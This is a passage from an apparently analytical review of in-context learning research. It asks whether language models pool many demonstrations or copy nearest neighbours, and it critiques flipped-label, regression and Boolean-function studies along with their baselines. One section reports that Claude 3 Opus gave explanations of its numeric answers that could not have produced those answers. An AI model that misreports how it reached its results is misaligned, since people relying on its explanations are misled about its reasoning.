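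They then tried telling the models about the flip. One instruction said that negative means positive and positive means negative, another told the model to ignore all prior knowledge, and a third told it to flip the meaning of every answer. Some instructions helped LLaMA 65B and Falcon 40B on film reviews when the prompt held few demonstrations. With long prompts, the instructions gave no advantage, and performance levelled off below the result with ordinary labels, as it had without instructions. The instructions had a surprisingly weak effect on LLaMA-2 70B. A gain from instructions wouldn't be evidence of pooling, since one sentence describes the whole mapping.

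### Whether the gap would close with more demonstrations

Kossen and colleagues infer from the flattening curves that no number of demonstrations can overcome the effect of the preference. This claim goes beyond their data. Their longest prompts, for LLaMA-2 on film reviews, held 140 demonstrations, and most held fewer than 80. A curve can look flat over that range and still rise slowly over the next thousand demonstrations.

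Their own results allow a rough test, because LLaMA 65B and LLaMA-2 70B are almost the same size but the newer model can take in about twice as much text. The table compares each model at its maximum input length.

| Task | LLaMA 65B: demonstrations | Accuracy gap | Entropy gap | LLaMA-2 70B: demonstrations | Accuracy gap | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 66 | 15 | 0.35 | 140 | 2 | 0.17 |
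| Subjective or objective | 37 | 8 | 0.14 | 79 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Financial news | 33 | 27 | 0.53 | 73 | 13 | 0.40 |
| Hate speech | 26 | 14 | 0.27 | 76 | 0 | 0.26 |
| News topics | 21 | 50 | 1.04 | 45 | 51 | 1.00 |

With the longer prompts, the accuracy gap is much smaller on four of the five tasks. The entropy gap shrinks less, and on hate speech it barely changes. The two models also differ in their training, so the extra demonstrations may not be the cause. In the 7-billion-parameter versions, the accuracy gap on film reviews was 34 points for LLaMA-2 and only 22 for LLaMA. Still, the comparison suggests that a lasting gap in confidence is more plausible than a lasting gap in accuracy.

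Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim that hundreds of demonstrations can overcome the preference, in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*. Later papers differ on which models it tested. Krishna Kumar cites it as showing that smaller models struggle to override label meanings even with hundreds of examples, which implies that it tested smaller models. Zou and colleagues say it tested only Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google model.

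If Zou and colleagues are right, the work can't support a conclusion about smaller models. A successful flip in one large model would still refute the idea that no model can overcome its preference, but it would not show how many demonstrations other models need. To answer Kossen and colleagues fully, a many-shot experiment would also have to report probabilities, because they had already found cases where the accuracy gap was close to zero but the confidence gap was not.

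### An override rate that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar reaches the most negative conclusion in this literature, that few-shot prompts cannot make models of 1 to 12 billion parameters override the meaning of their labels. The study covered eight models from the LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families on eight classification tasks, with one, two, four or eight demonstrations. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in all 320 combinations of model, task and random seed.

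The paper introduces this rate as correctness under the flipped meanings, but the formula measures something else. Let y\* be the true label of a query and φ(y\*) the label that the flipped mapping assigns to it. The override rate is the share of queries on which the model's answer equals y\* and also equals φ(y\*). Since the mapping gives every label a different one, no answer can equal both. For a positive review, the possibilities are:

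| Model's answer | Equals the true label ("positive") | Equals the flipped label ("negative") | Counts as an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | yes | no | no |
| negative | no | yes | no |

A model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would also have an override rate of zero. The same is true for the tasks with three or four labels, where rotating the labels leaves none in place. All 320 zeros follow from the definition, so they contain no information about the models.

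The study also reports the share of answers that match the flipped label, which is the informative figure. For LLaMA-3.1 8B Instruct with eight flipped demonstrations, it was 52.6% on SST-2 and 51.6% on IMDB, another set of film reviews. With ordinary demonstrations, the same model disagreed with the true label on 7.5% of the SST-2 sentences, so the flipped demonstrations changed its answers on a large part of that dataset.

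With two labels, every valid answer that isn't the true label must be the flipped one. We can therefore work out the share for the other models by subtracting their reported accuracy from 100%. These are the results for SST-2:

| Model | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B Base | 22% | 17% | 34% | 63% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B Instruct | 13% | 24% | 31% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 22% | 35% | 48% |
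| LLaMA-3.2 3B Instruct | 24% | 28% | 32% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13% | 13% | 19% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 15% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16% | 21% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13% | 12% | 15% | 18% |

Every model's share is highest at eight demonstrations, and for most it is still rising quickly. LLaMA-3.1 8B Base nearly doubles its share between four and eight. Two models end with accuracy below 50% against the true labels, which Wei and colleagues treated as an override. There is no sign that the models had reached a limit by eight demonstrations, where the study stopped and about where the other flipped-label experiments began.

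Each prompt also began with an instruction that the model was a sentiment classifier and should classify the review as "POS" or "NEG". This instruction called for the ordinary labels, so the flipped demonstrations contradicted it. Wei and colleagues used a neutral format that marked only the input and the output, so the two studies differ in more than their models.

Results on some of the other tasks are harder to interpret. On ETHOS, a set of comments that the model must check for hate speech, four of the eight models gave the flipped answer more than half the time. But three of those four had been wrong more often than right before they saw any demonstrations, so the flipped labels mostly matched the answers they already tended to give. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same, LLaMA-3.2 3B gave the flipped answer 65% of the time, but it was failing at the task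 rather than following the flip, since it was also wrong 57% of the time with ordinary labels.

Krishna Kumar's claim that flipped demonstrations produce incoherent answers has better support on tasks with more than two labels. On news topics, LLaMA-3.1 8B Instruct gave the true label 43.9% of the time, the flipped label 20.8%, and neither 35.3%. But the prompt had only eight demonstrations, an average of two for each of the four topics, which is very little for learning a rotation of the labels.

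The paper also argues that demonstrations refine a model's existing answers and never replace them. One of its own results with ordinary labels counts against this. On a set of duplicate questions, where LLaMA-3.1 8B Instruct's original answers were poor, eight demonstrations raised its accuracy from 40.6% to 78.4%. Only 34.9% of the new answers matched the old ones, so the demonstrations replaced most of them.

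### Models with little or no attention

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, ran flipped-label tests on seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Three were transformers. Two, Mamba and Mamba2, were state-space models, which read text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size instead of attending to earlier positions. The other two, Hymba and Zamba2, were hybrids with both kinds of component.

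The experiments used 16 classification datasets and between 4 and 32 demonstrations. Each correct label was consistently replaced with one of the incorrect ones in both the demonstrations and the test questions, and the score was how often the model chose the replacement. All seven models did better with demonstrations than without them. The models with attention gained the most as the prompt grew.

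Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that all the models can learn unseen associations from a prompt. But they compare each model with its own score without demonstrations, and a model can beat that score without learning the new mapping. Suppose a model answers 80% of ordinary two-choice questions correctly. Without demonstrations, it would match the flipped labels 20% of the time. If the demonstrations merely made it guess at random, its score would rise 30 points, to 50%.

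The results count against the idea that small models ignore flipped labels entirely. The effect also appears in Mamba and Mamba2, so it does not depend on attention. When either of these two models reaches the query, it can't go back to a single demonstration and read its label, so it can use only what is already in its running summary.

A state-space model must compress the prompt into a summary, but a summary can still act like a lookup, as it does in linear attention. The compressed prompt may give more weight to demonstrations similar to the query, so compression does not prove pooling.

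### Model size

The three PaLM models give the cleanest comparison by size because they share the same training data and method. Wei and colleagues found that the larger ones moved further towards the flipped labels. LLaMA-2 showed a similar pattern on film reviews, where the accuracy gap shrank from 34 points to 14 and then to 2 as model size increased. But size did not help LLaMA-2 on news topics, and the Gemma models in Krishna Kumar's study show no steady trend, because the 4-billion-parameter version followed the flipped labels less often than both the smaller and the larger one.

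Shi and colleagues offer a theory of why size might matter. They study the linear attention layer described earlier, whose prediction is (Σ yᵢ xᵢ) · Mx, with trained weights M. The layer is trained on prompts of N demonstrations with labels yᵢ = w · xᵢ, and each prompt has a new random w. They measure the layer's size by the rank of M, the number of independent input directions it can use.

Let λᵢ be the variance of the inputs along direction i, and vᵢ the strength with which the layer uses that direction. Apart from a constant factor, and leaving out the part that training cannot reduce, each direction adds this amount to the training error:

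Tᵢ λᵢ² (vᵢ − 1/Tᵢ)², where Tᵢ = (1 + 1/N) λᵢ + (Σ λⱼ)/N.

Setting vᵢ = 1/Tᵢ removes the error. A layer of low rank can't do this for every direction, and leaving one out (vᵢ = 0) adds an error of λᵢ²/Tᵢ, which increases with λᵢ. The best small layer therefore uses only the directions with the largest variance, while a large layer uses every direction.

For example, suppose there are two directions with variances of 1 and 0.1, and N is 20. A small layer uses only the first, with a strength of 0.90. A large layer also uses the second, with a strength of 6.25, because it has to amplify a weak signal, and it also amplifies any random errors in the labels. These errors add variance to the prediction in proportion to Σ vᵢ²λᵢ², which is 0.82 for the small layer and 1.21 for the large one, about 48% more.

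This gives a reason why random labels might hurt larger models more, and Shi and colleagues report experiments with LLaMA models that agree with their analysis. The analysis does not explain why larger models follow a consistent flip. Flipping every label reverses the prediction whatever the rank of M, so small and large layers flip equally well. The layer also has no preference for either labeling, because w is equally likely to point either way during training. A theory of flipping would need to include such a preference and explain why demonstrations outweigh it more easily in a larger model.

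### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, the extra training that Flan-PaLM received, generally makes models less likely to follow flipped labels. In the study by Wei and colleagues, every Flan-PaLM model stayed closer to the true labels than the PaLM model of the same size. Among the Falcon models, the instruction-tuned version had the larger accuracy gap in seven of the eight comparisons in the table above. The exception was the 40-billion-parameter model on news topics. On film reviews from SST-2, the base LLaMA-3.1 8B model followed the flip on 63% of sentences and the instruction-tuned version on 53%.

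Instruction tuning does not seem to stop models from learning from the pairs. With arbitrary labels, Flan-PaLM 8B was on average 9.6 points more accurate than PaLM 8B. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens both a model's ability to learn new mappings and its preference for the label meanings it learned in pretraining, but strengthens the preference more. That makes sense if the instructions in the training data nearly always use words like "positive" in their usual meaning.

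However, the best result came from an InstructGPT model, text-davinci-002, which was also instruction-tuned and followed the flipped labels more closely than any PaLM model. OpenAI had not published enough detail about its size or training to compare it with an untuned version, so we can't tell whether tuning helped or hurt. But the result shows that an instruction-tuned model can follow flipped labels on most queries.

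### Number of demonstrations

Adding demonstrations usually moves models towards the flipped labels, at least at first. The shares in Krishna Kumar's study rose up to eight demonstrations, and the models Wang and colleagues tested kept improving up to 32. Kossen and colleagues used as many as 140 demonstrations and found that accuracy approached the ordinary level in the best cases, but confidence stayed lower.

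None of these studies reached the hundreds of demonstrations that the many-shot claim concerns. They also provide little evidence about today's largest systems, since their most recent models date from early 2025 and the largest of those has 12 billion parameters. Differences in shot count explain part of the apparent conflict between the studies. Eight demonstrations moved LLaMA-3.1 8B Instruct to an even split on film reviews, but there is little reason to treat that as a permanent limit when Kossen and colleagues used up to 17 times as many.

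Their conventional learner, which would overcome any preference with enough data, is also an ideal by their own definition. They cite an earlier finding by Tianyu Gao and colleagues that replacement labels can lower performance even when researchers change a model's weights by fine-tuning it. Pretraining preferences may therefore be hard to remove by any method, and a performance gap with flipped labels doesn't necessarily show a weakness specific to in-context learning.

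### What a flip says about pooling

A successful flip alone doesn't show how many demonstrations contributed, but the plateau in confidence is somewhat more informative. Suppose the model's log-odds are its preference plus a contribution from the demonstrations. If each demonstration adds a fixed amount of evidence, that contribution keeps growing, and the probability of the flipped answer approaches 1.

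A similarity vote, by contrast, is an average of the labels, so it stops growing once nearly all the weight is on demonstrations with the same label. If such a vote could change the log-odds by at most 5, and the preference were worth 2.94 (a probability of 95%), the two would add up to 7.94 with ordinary labels, giving the demonstrated label a probability of more than 99.9%. With flipped labels, the preference would be subtracted from the vote, leaving 2.06, or about 89%. More demonstrations would not close the gap between 89% and 99.9%.

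If the plateau is real, it counts against a model that keeps adding up evidence without limit, but not against pooling in general, because a vote over the whole prompt has the same ceiling as a vote among three neighbours.

Kossen and colleagues also tested copying more directly. In prompts with 10 demonstrations from the film-review set, they included the query itself as a demonstration, labeled according to the current mapping. A model that copies the label of the closest match would then always be right. One copy of the query raised accuracy with flipped and arbitrary labels, but not to 100%. With four copies, accuracy was 100% for every kind of label.

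These models were therefore not simply copying from the single closest demonstration. But an exact match helped, and four helped more, as we would expect from a similarity vote competing with a preference. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model might reasonably allow for one label being a mistake. The published result averages over several models, so it doesn't show whether some came closer to pure copying than others.

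Kossen and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 70B with a growing share of the film-review labels replaced by random ones. The model's confidence dropped once 20% of the labels were random, but its accuracy stayed roughly constant until the share reached about 60%. In a task with two equally common labels, randomising 60% of them makes about 30% wrong.

A model that copied one neighbour's label would have lost accuracy steadily, falling to about 70% at that point. The pretraining preference favours the correct labels here, so it may have helped keep accuracy up, although it did not prevent the sharp drop when all the labels were random. Combining several labels would also have helped. If each label had a 30% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among eleven reviews with the same sentiment as the query would still be right about 92% of the time, and all eleven could be close neighbours of the query.

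## Experiments with new input-output functions

Some mappings are newer to a model than others. When "foo" stands for hostile reviews, only the label is new, whereas a random function of 16 integers has no counterpart in ordinary text. The experiments below are ordered roughly from new labels to new functions, so pretraining can contribute less to the answers in the later ones.

For each experiment, we need to know how well a nearest-neighbour learner would have done with the same demonstrations. Only two of the studies, one on predicting numbers and one on strings of bits, made that comparison for pretrained language models, so we have to rely on rough estimates for the others. All the models date from early 2024 or before. Today's systems would probably score higher, but their scores on the same tests would often be just as ambiguous.

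### Arbitrary labels

Wei and colleagues tested models on seven text tasks with ordinary labels and again with "foo" and "bar", using 16 demonstrations per class. Small models lost a lot of accuracy with the new labels, and most large ones lost very little. The exception was davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, which on many tasks lost more than the smaller models in its family.

Some tasks were much harder than others. Even small models did better than chance at classifying film reviews, subjective sentences, financial news and question types. On textual entailment, with eight demonstrations per class, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter PaLM models were near chance, and only the 540-billion-parameter model did well. The two smaller Codex models were near chance on both entailment and hate speech, while the largest, code-davinci-002, scored above 80%.

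Entailment is a better test of copying than sentiment. Each input has two sentences, and the label depends on how they relate. Two inputs about the same election can have opposite labels, so a model that copied the label of the demonstration with the most similar topic would do little better than chance. code-davinci-002 scored too high to have been copying in this way. But it also scored above 80% on entailment with ordinary labels, so it could already recognise entailment and only had to learn which nonsense word went with it. In principle, one demonstration of each label is enough for that. The model could also have compared inputs by whether the second sentence follows from the first, and copied the label of a matching demonstration.

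On most tasks, code-davinci-002 did about equally well with numbers, letters or names of fruit as labels, and swapping the two labels in a pair made little difference, Wei and colleagues found. Kossen and colleagues used "A" and "B" as labels, and their models learned either assignment equally well. The models learned these labels more slowly than ordinary ones but faster than flipped ones.

### Demonstrations from another dataset

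Wei and colleagues also tested four InstructGPT models with demonstrations from one dataset and queries from another. They used SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, which both contain sentences from film reviews, and kept the "foo" and "bar" labels. The table lists the models from smallest to largest, assuming that their names reflect their sizes.

| Demonstrations | Queries | text-ada-001 | text-babbage-001 | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 |
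|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 80% | 91% | 94% | 93% |
| SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | 54% | 63% | 90% | 93% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | 44% | 61% | 90% | 92% |

A model that relies on surface similarity should do worse when the queries come from a different dataset from the examples. The two smaller models did much worse, while the two larger ones hardly changed, which suggests that the larger ones respond to sentiment rather than to features specific to one dataset.

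The test is weaker than it sounds because SST-2's sentences come from the Rotten Tomatoes collection. The two datasets barely differ in subject, vocabulary or style, so a query can have equally close neighbours in either. This also makes it hard to explain why the smaller models collapsed. Hotel reviews would be better queries, but a model that measures similarity by sentiment could still pass the test by copying the labels of similar examples.

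Another experiment in the same study bears on what counts as similar for these models. Wei and colleagues replaced a growing share of the words in a prompt with other words from the same prompt, replacing each word the same way throughout. If "dull" becomes "river" everywhere, two reviews that shared the word "dull" now share "river". A learner that only counts shared words would be almost unaffected. But once every word had been replaced, even PaLM 540B and code-davinci-002 did no better than guessing on almost every dataset.

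So if these models classify by similarity, the similarity depends mostly on meaning, which they learned in pretraining. This evidence is limited because counting shared words among 32 short reviews would probably work poorly even before the scrambling.

The one exception was a dataset of questions sorted by the type of answer they call for. Wei and colleagues could not explain it, but word matching may be the reason. Questions with "who" are usually about a person and questions with "where" about a place, and a consistent replacement for "who" is just as good a clue. Because there were six classes, the prompt also had 96 demonstrations in which the model could find a matching word.

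### Telling two authors apart

The private messages that Kossen and colleagues used cannot have appeared in any model's training data. They took the last 151 messages that two of them had exchanged on Slack, a workplace chat service, and discarded 42, such as web links and meeting notes, which left 58 messages by one author and 51 by the other. They cut each message to at most 200 characters and presented the messages in random order, each labeled with its author.

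Always naming the author with more messages would be right 53% of the time. All three LLaMA-2 models did better than guessing, and the larger ones did best. Falcon 7B Instruct was the only model in the study that didn't beat guessing.

Pretraining could still help, because a model may already know which habits distinguish writers, such as punctuation, greetings or sentence length. It has to learn from the prompt which habits belong to which author. Kossen and colleagues published six of the messages as examples. Two of the three by the second author end with an exclamation mark, and none of the three by the first author do. Six messages are too few to establish a pattern, but such a habit would be enough for a model to beat guessing.

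The study compared the models only with guessing, and its design may have favored copying. When one author sent several messages in a row, each counted as a separate input, so a query about a travel plan could share the prompt with the same author's next message about that plan. Copying the label of the message closest in topic would then give the right answer, but it would give the wrong one if that message was the other author's reply. We therefore can't tell how well copying would have done overall. Taking the demonstrations and queries from different conversations would have removed most of this problem.

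### Linear classification with 16 numbers

Wei and colleagues went further from language with a task made only of integers. To create one prompt, they

- drew 16 random integers from 1 to 1,000 as the coefficients a;
- drew 16 more as a pivot point p, and set the threshold t = a · p, the sum of each coefficient times the matching coordinate;
- drew 16 random points x with a · x above t and 16 with a · x at or below it, and gave the two groups different labels;
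- drew one more random point as the query.

The model sees only the points and their labels. In two dimensions, for example, coefficients of 200 and 700 and a pivot at (500, 300) give a threshold of 310,000. The weighted sum for the point (900, 100) is 250,000, so that point belongs to the lower group.

In 16 dimensions, code-davinci-002 was about 69% accurate, 19 points better than guessing. With 100 queries, the standard error of that accuracy is nearly 5 points. The smaller Codex models beat guessing by at most 9 points. code-davinci-002 stayed above chance with up to 64 dimensions. The PaLM models could all do the task with 8 dimensions, the most that fitted in their prompts, and size made little difference. No language model beat a support vector machine.

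The study had no nearest-neighbour baseline, but we can estimate one. In 16 dimensions random points are all far apart, and the closest of 32 is typically about 70% as far from the query as an average one. If the threshold is near the middle of the range, a rough geometric calculation suggests that this closest point has the same label as the query about 66% of the time. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, by Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, reports a measured accuracy close to this on a similar task, 70% for a nearest-neighbour learner on linear rules over 20 bits with 69 demonstrations. The thresholds in the task with integers are often off-centre, which changes the figure, but an accuracy of 69% is well within the range that copying the closest example's label could reach.

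The task is also easier than estimating 16 coefficients. They are all positive, so larger coordinates always push a point towards the upper group. A learner could ignore the coefficients, add up the query's coordinates, and find only the cut-off between large and small totals. For random coefficients in this range, the correlation between this total and the true score is about 0.87. With a threshold in the middle, the total alone would put about 83% of queries in the right group. Code-davinci-002 scored below 83%, so its result is not evidence that it estimated the 16 coefficients.

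### Predicting numbers

Copying is easier to detect in regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, because errors vary in size. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models lists of inputs and outputs as plain text and told them to reply with only a number. Most prompts had 50 examples, and each result is an average over 100 random datasets. They compared the models with standard statistical methods that learned from the same examples.

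In one task the inputs had three features, but the output depended on only one of them, multiplied by a random weight between 0 and 100. The average errors were:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Vacareanu and colleagues added no noise to the outputs but rounded the inputs to two decimal places, which shifts an input by 0.0025 on average. With a typical weight of 50, the rounding alone causes an error of about 0.125, so linear regression and Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, were both close to the best possible result.

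Copying the output of the closest example cannot explain Claude 3 Opus's error of 0.14. The inputs follow a bell curve, and even near its centre, where they are densest, the closest of 50 values is about 0.025 away from the query. If examples were matched only on the feature that matters, that distance would give an average error of about 1.25, nine times as large as Claude 3 Opus's. GPT-4's error of 2.26 is large enough to be compatible with this kind of copying.

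A more refined local method could do much better than copying. On a straight line, a weighted average of the two closest values is exact if they lie on either side of the query. But the method would first need to identify which of the three features to use, which a single demonstration doesn't reveal. Claude 3 Opus must therefore have learned something about the rule from the prompt.

This still doesn't show that the model used all 50 demonstrations. The function has only three weights and a constant, so without noise, four demonstrations are usually enough to determine it almost exactly. Noisy outputs would test pooling better, because a learner would have to average over many demonstrations to estimate the function accurately.

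### Seventy nearest-neighbour baselines

Vacareanu and colleagues also tested whether the language models were just doing nearest-neighbour prediction. They tried 70 versions of the method, with 1 to 11 neighbours, equal or distance-based weights, and five ways of measuring distance. For each dataset they picked the best version after seeing the results, which favours the nearest-neighbour baseline.

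The nine best methods were language models on every dataset in this comparison except Friedman #1, one of three standard test functions by the statistician Jerome Friedman. On Friedman #1, only Claude 3 Opus and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet beat every nearest-neighbour version. Vacareanu and colleagues write that these two models did so on all datasets. That claim cannot include two datasets from their main experiments, which they generated with random neural networks, because at least one of three nearest-neighbour versions beat Claude 3 Opus on each.

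The baseline had a handicap on some of the functions. Friedman #2 is

y = √(x₁² + (x₂x₃ − 1/(x₂x₄))²),

where x₂ ranges from about 126 to 1,759 and x₃ from 0 to 1. The two features matter about equally, because the formula multiplies them. But the published code measures distance on the raw numbers, so the full range of x₃ counts for no more than a change of 1 in x₂. The method therefore picks neighbours almost entirely by x₂ and nearly ignores x₃. Friedman #3 uses the same ranges. In Friedman #1, all the features range from 0 to 1, so the distances are sensible, and this is where most of the language models lost to the baseline. Rescaling the features would have made the other comparisons fairer.

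This handicap can't explain the results on linear functions, where the features all have the same scale and the best language models still won. Nor can it explain the result on a function that Vacareanu and colleagues invented, because it has only one input:

y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100), with x between 0 and 100.

The curve is a rising line with waves on it. In the main comparison, eight of the ten best methods for predicting it were language models. But their success suggests local prediction. A single straight line fits the curve badly, while 50 demonstrations lie only two units apart on average, so a method that interpolates between the closest ones does well. Vacareanu and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour methods work well on this curve. The same model may fit a global rule when the data are linear and interpolate when they are not.

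They took several precautions against memorised answers. Besides inventing functions, they gave three models the name of the Friedman dataset that the examples came from. The name should have helped if the models had memorised the formulas, but they found no significant difference after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Up to 500 demonstrations

GPT-4's predictions kept improving as Vacareanu and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 20 to 500. Across five non-linear functions and all prompt lengths, GPT-4 beat a random forest in 92% of cases, gradient boosting in 51%, and linear regression with polynomial terms in 40%. This is the only experiment in this group that tests a pretrained model in the many-shot range, but the improvement with length fits both accounts, and the experiment leaves out the nearest-neighbour baseline.

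We might hope to settle the matter by asking the models how they reached their answers. Vacareanu and colleagues collected such explanations from Claude 3 Opus and found them unreliable:

- For a linear function of one feature, the model divided the output by the input in two demonstrations, got about 39.8 both times, and multiplied the query by that. If this is how it works, it used 2 demonstrations out of 50.
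- For Friedman #2, it wrote out a linear formula and gave the result as 436.60, close to the true value of 434.54. The formula actually comes to 4,070.70.
- For the wavy line, its explanation led to an answer of 40.69. When it replied with a number only, it answered 30.91, and the true value was 30.86.
- For a linear function of two features, it claimed to average the two nearest neighbours, examples 50 and 54. The prompt had only 50 examples.

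The second and third cases show that the procedure in the explanation can't have produced the good answer, so we can't take the first or last case as evidence for a rule or for copying.

### Boolean functions

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B on Boolean functions that label strings of 5, 7 or 15 bits as 0 or 1. One type was the conjunction, which gives 1 only if certain bits have certain values, such as 1 for bit 2 and 0 for bit 6. Another was the majority function, which gives the more common value among a hidden subset of the bits. They prompted the model to work out the function from the examples and label the last string, without saying what kind of function it was.

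With 5 and 7 bits, all three models did at least as well as a nearest-neighbour baseline. With 15 bits, GPT-4 was still slightly better than the baseline. Each score for the OpenAI models comes from 100 random functions, so the standard error is around 4 points and a slight lead could be due to chance.

The shorter strings are also a poor test of generalisation, because the prompt often contained the query itself. There are only 32 strings of 5 bits, and the experimenters drew up to 50 of them for each function. If all strings are equally likely, the chance of an exact repeat in the longest prompts is:

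| Bits | Possible strings | Demonstrations | Chance that the query is among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 45 | 76% |
| 7 | 128 | 45 | 30% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 95 | 0.3% |

With 5 bits, a model could answer most of the later queries by finding the same string in the prompt and copying its label. Only the 15-bit results come almost entirely from strings the model had not seen there.

Bhattamishra and colleagues argue that training data can't have contained these functions, since there are more than 10³⁰ ways to label all the strings of 7 bits. But they drew their functions from smaller families. Each bit in a conjunction must be 1, must be 0, or doesn't matter, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 conjunctions of 7 bits, and there are only 128 majority functions. "All of these must be true" and "most of these are true" are also familiar ideas. The model still has to infer from the prompt which bits matter,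 but it doesn't have to invent the type of rule.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested parity over a hidden subset of the bits, which can separate rule-learning from copying better than the other two types of function. The language models scored above chance but only about as well as the nearest-neighbour baseline, so there was no sign that they had found the rule. The researchers say they have no evidence that the models use nearest neighbours, gradient descent or any other specific algorithm.

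### Transformers trained on the functions themselves

The clearest successes come from small transformers that researchers train for the purpose. Garg and colleagues introduced the method in 2022. They trained transformers from scratch on prompts made from random linear functions, with a new function in every prompt, and Wei and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to least squares. For a prompt with m examples of a function f, the training process reduces

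(1/m) Σ ℓ(ŷₖ, f(xₖ)),

where ŷₖ is the prediction for the k-th input from the examples before it, and ℓ measures the error. Because the function keeps changing, the network can't store it in its weights, and it has to learn a method for working it out from the prompt.

Bhattamishra and colleagues did the same with Boolean functions, training a separate transformer for each type of function. They compared the transformers with two simple learners, a nearest-neighbour learner and one that averages over the whole prompt. The averaging learner works like the linear attention layer described earlier, but without trained weights. The table gives the accuracy on the last string in the prompt, after 69 to 139 demonstrations.

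| Type of function | Bits | Whole-prompt average | Nearest neighbour | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 28 | 68.2% | 81.3% | 100.0% |
| Majority | 28 | 80.9% | 67.8% | 91.5% |
| Linear rule with integer weights | 20 | 81.7% | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| Linear rule with weights −1, 0 or 1 and a varying threshold | 28 | 70.7% | 77.1% | 85.3% |
| Parity of 2 hidden bits | 10 | 48.5% | 81.7% | 53.7% |
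| Parity of 3 hidden bits | 20 | 50.7% | 55.3% | 49.1% |

On the first four types, the transformer beat both simple learners by a clear margin, so it must have used the demonstrations more effectively than copying or plain averaging does.

On parity of two bits, the transformer did much worse than the nearest-neighbour learner, which does well here because a close neighbour usually agrees with the query on both hidden bits. When Bhattamishra and colleagues labelled most of the strings in each prompt by their nearest neighbour and trained a transformer on these prompts, it reached 100% accuracy. A transformer can therefore learn to copy a neighbour's label, but it doesn't automatically fall back on copying when it can't find the rule.

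They also trained transformers on prompts that open with a teaching sequence, a short list of examples that only one function in the family fits. After the sequence, the transformers labelled every later string correctly. For a conjunction of k conditions, the sequence has k + 2 examples, but the first two already give the answer. Both meet all the conditions, and the bits that don't matter are all 0 in the first and all 1 in the second, so the bits that stay the same are the ones in the conditions. A transformer that has seen thousands of such sequences could learn to compare these two examples and ignore the rest, so its correct labels don't show that it combines many demonstrations. For parity of k hidden bits, the sequence has k examples and the model needs them all, as in the eight-bit case earlier, but k is small, far below the hundreds of demonstrations in a many-shot prompt.

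### Why the results do not carry over to language models

These transformers are trained on exactly the task they are tested on, and the method they learn depends on the prompts used in training. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that a transformer trained on ordinary conjunction prompts couldn't take advantage of a teaching sequence, while one trained only with teaching sequences did badly without them. A transformer trained on a mix of the two handled both. Language models train on text, which seldom lists a hundred random strings with labels from a hidden rule, so we can't assume that they learn the same methods as these transformers.

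The input format also differs, because the small transformers receive each string of bits as a single unit, while a language model receives it as a series of tokens that it first has to combine.

An experiment with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, avoids the difference in format. Bhattamishra and colleagues froze its pretrained weights and trained only a new input layer and a new output layer, so that it could take in each string as one unit. On conjunctions, it did somewhat better than the nearest-neighbour baseline but fell well short of the nearly perfect score of a fully trained transformer. The same network with random frozen weights did much worse, so pretraining on text had helped GPT-2 with the task.

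Training on text had given GPT-2, among other things, the ability to copy. On prompts whose labels followed the nearest neighbour, the frozen GPT-2 was almost perfect, while the network with random weights did little better than guess. Because the new layers had been trained on this task, the result shows only that a model trained on text contains parts that can do nearest-neighbour prediction, not how often a language model uses them on ordinary prompts.

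## Removing, selecting and reordering demonstrations

A language model may have parts that can copy the label of a demonstration close to the query, but seldom use them. One way to test whether it uses them is to change the demonstrations or their order and measure how its answers change. A model that copies should do well when the prompt contains many demonstrations close to the query, and badly when those are missing.

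Nearly all of these experiments use ordinary labels, which agree with the pretraining preference. They show which demonstrations help with a familiar kind of task, so their results may not hold for flipped labels and new mappings.

### Similar examples against random ones

Bertsch and colleagues filled some prompts with demonstrations drawn at random and others with the training examples most similar to each query. They measured similarity with BM25, a formula that scores texts by the words they share. Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters, and the longest prompts held 2,000 demonstrations.

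On BANKING77, the model sorts customers' messages into 77 categories such as "card not working". Choosing demonstrations similar to the message being sorted raised accuracy by 51.5 points when the prompt had one demonstration, and by 4.9 points when it had 1,500. In the longest prompts, the gain was at most 5 points on every dataset, and it was 1.8 points on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type.

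This decline looks like evidence for pooling, because a model that learns from the whole prompt shouldn't need hand-picked neighbours. But a model that copies neighbours would show the same decline, because a large random sample already contains some. BANKING77 has 10,003 training examples. If all 77 labels were equally common, a random prompt would contain useful examples with roughly these probabilities:

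| Random demonstrations | Chance that the right label appears at all | Chance of including one of the query's ten closest examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 12% | 1% |
| 100 | 73% | 10% |
| 1,500 | over 99.9% | 80% |

A single random demonstration almost never has the right label for the query, so any kind of learner would benefit greatly from a search for similar demonstrations. With 1,500 random demonstrations, the prompt already contains a close match for most queries. Retrieved and random prompts also become more alike as they grow, because Bertsch and colleagues added random examples once BM25 found no more that shared a word with the query.

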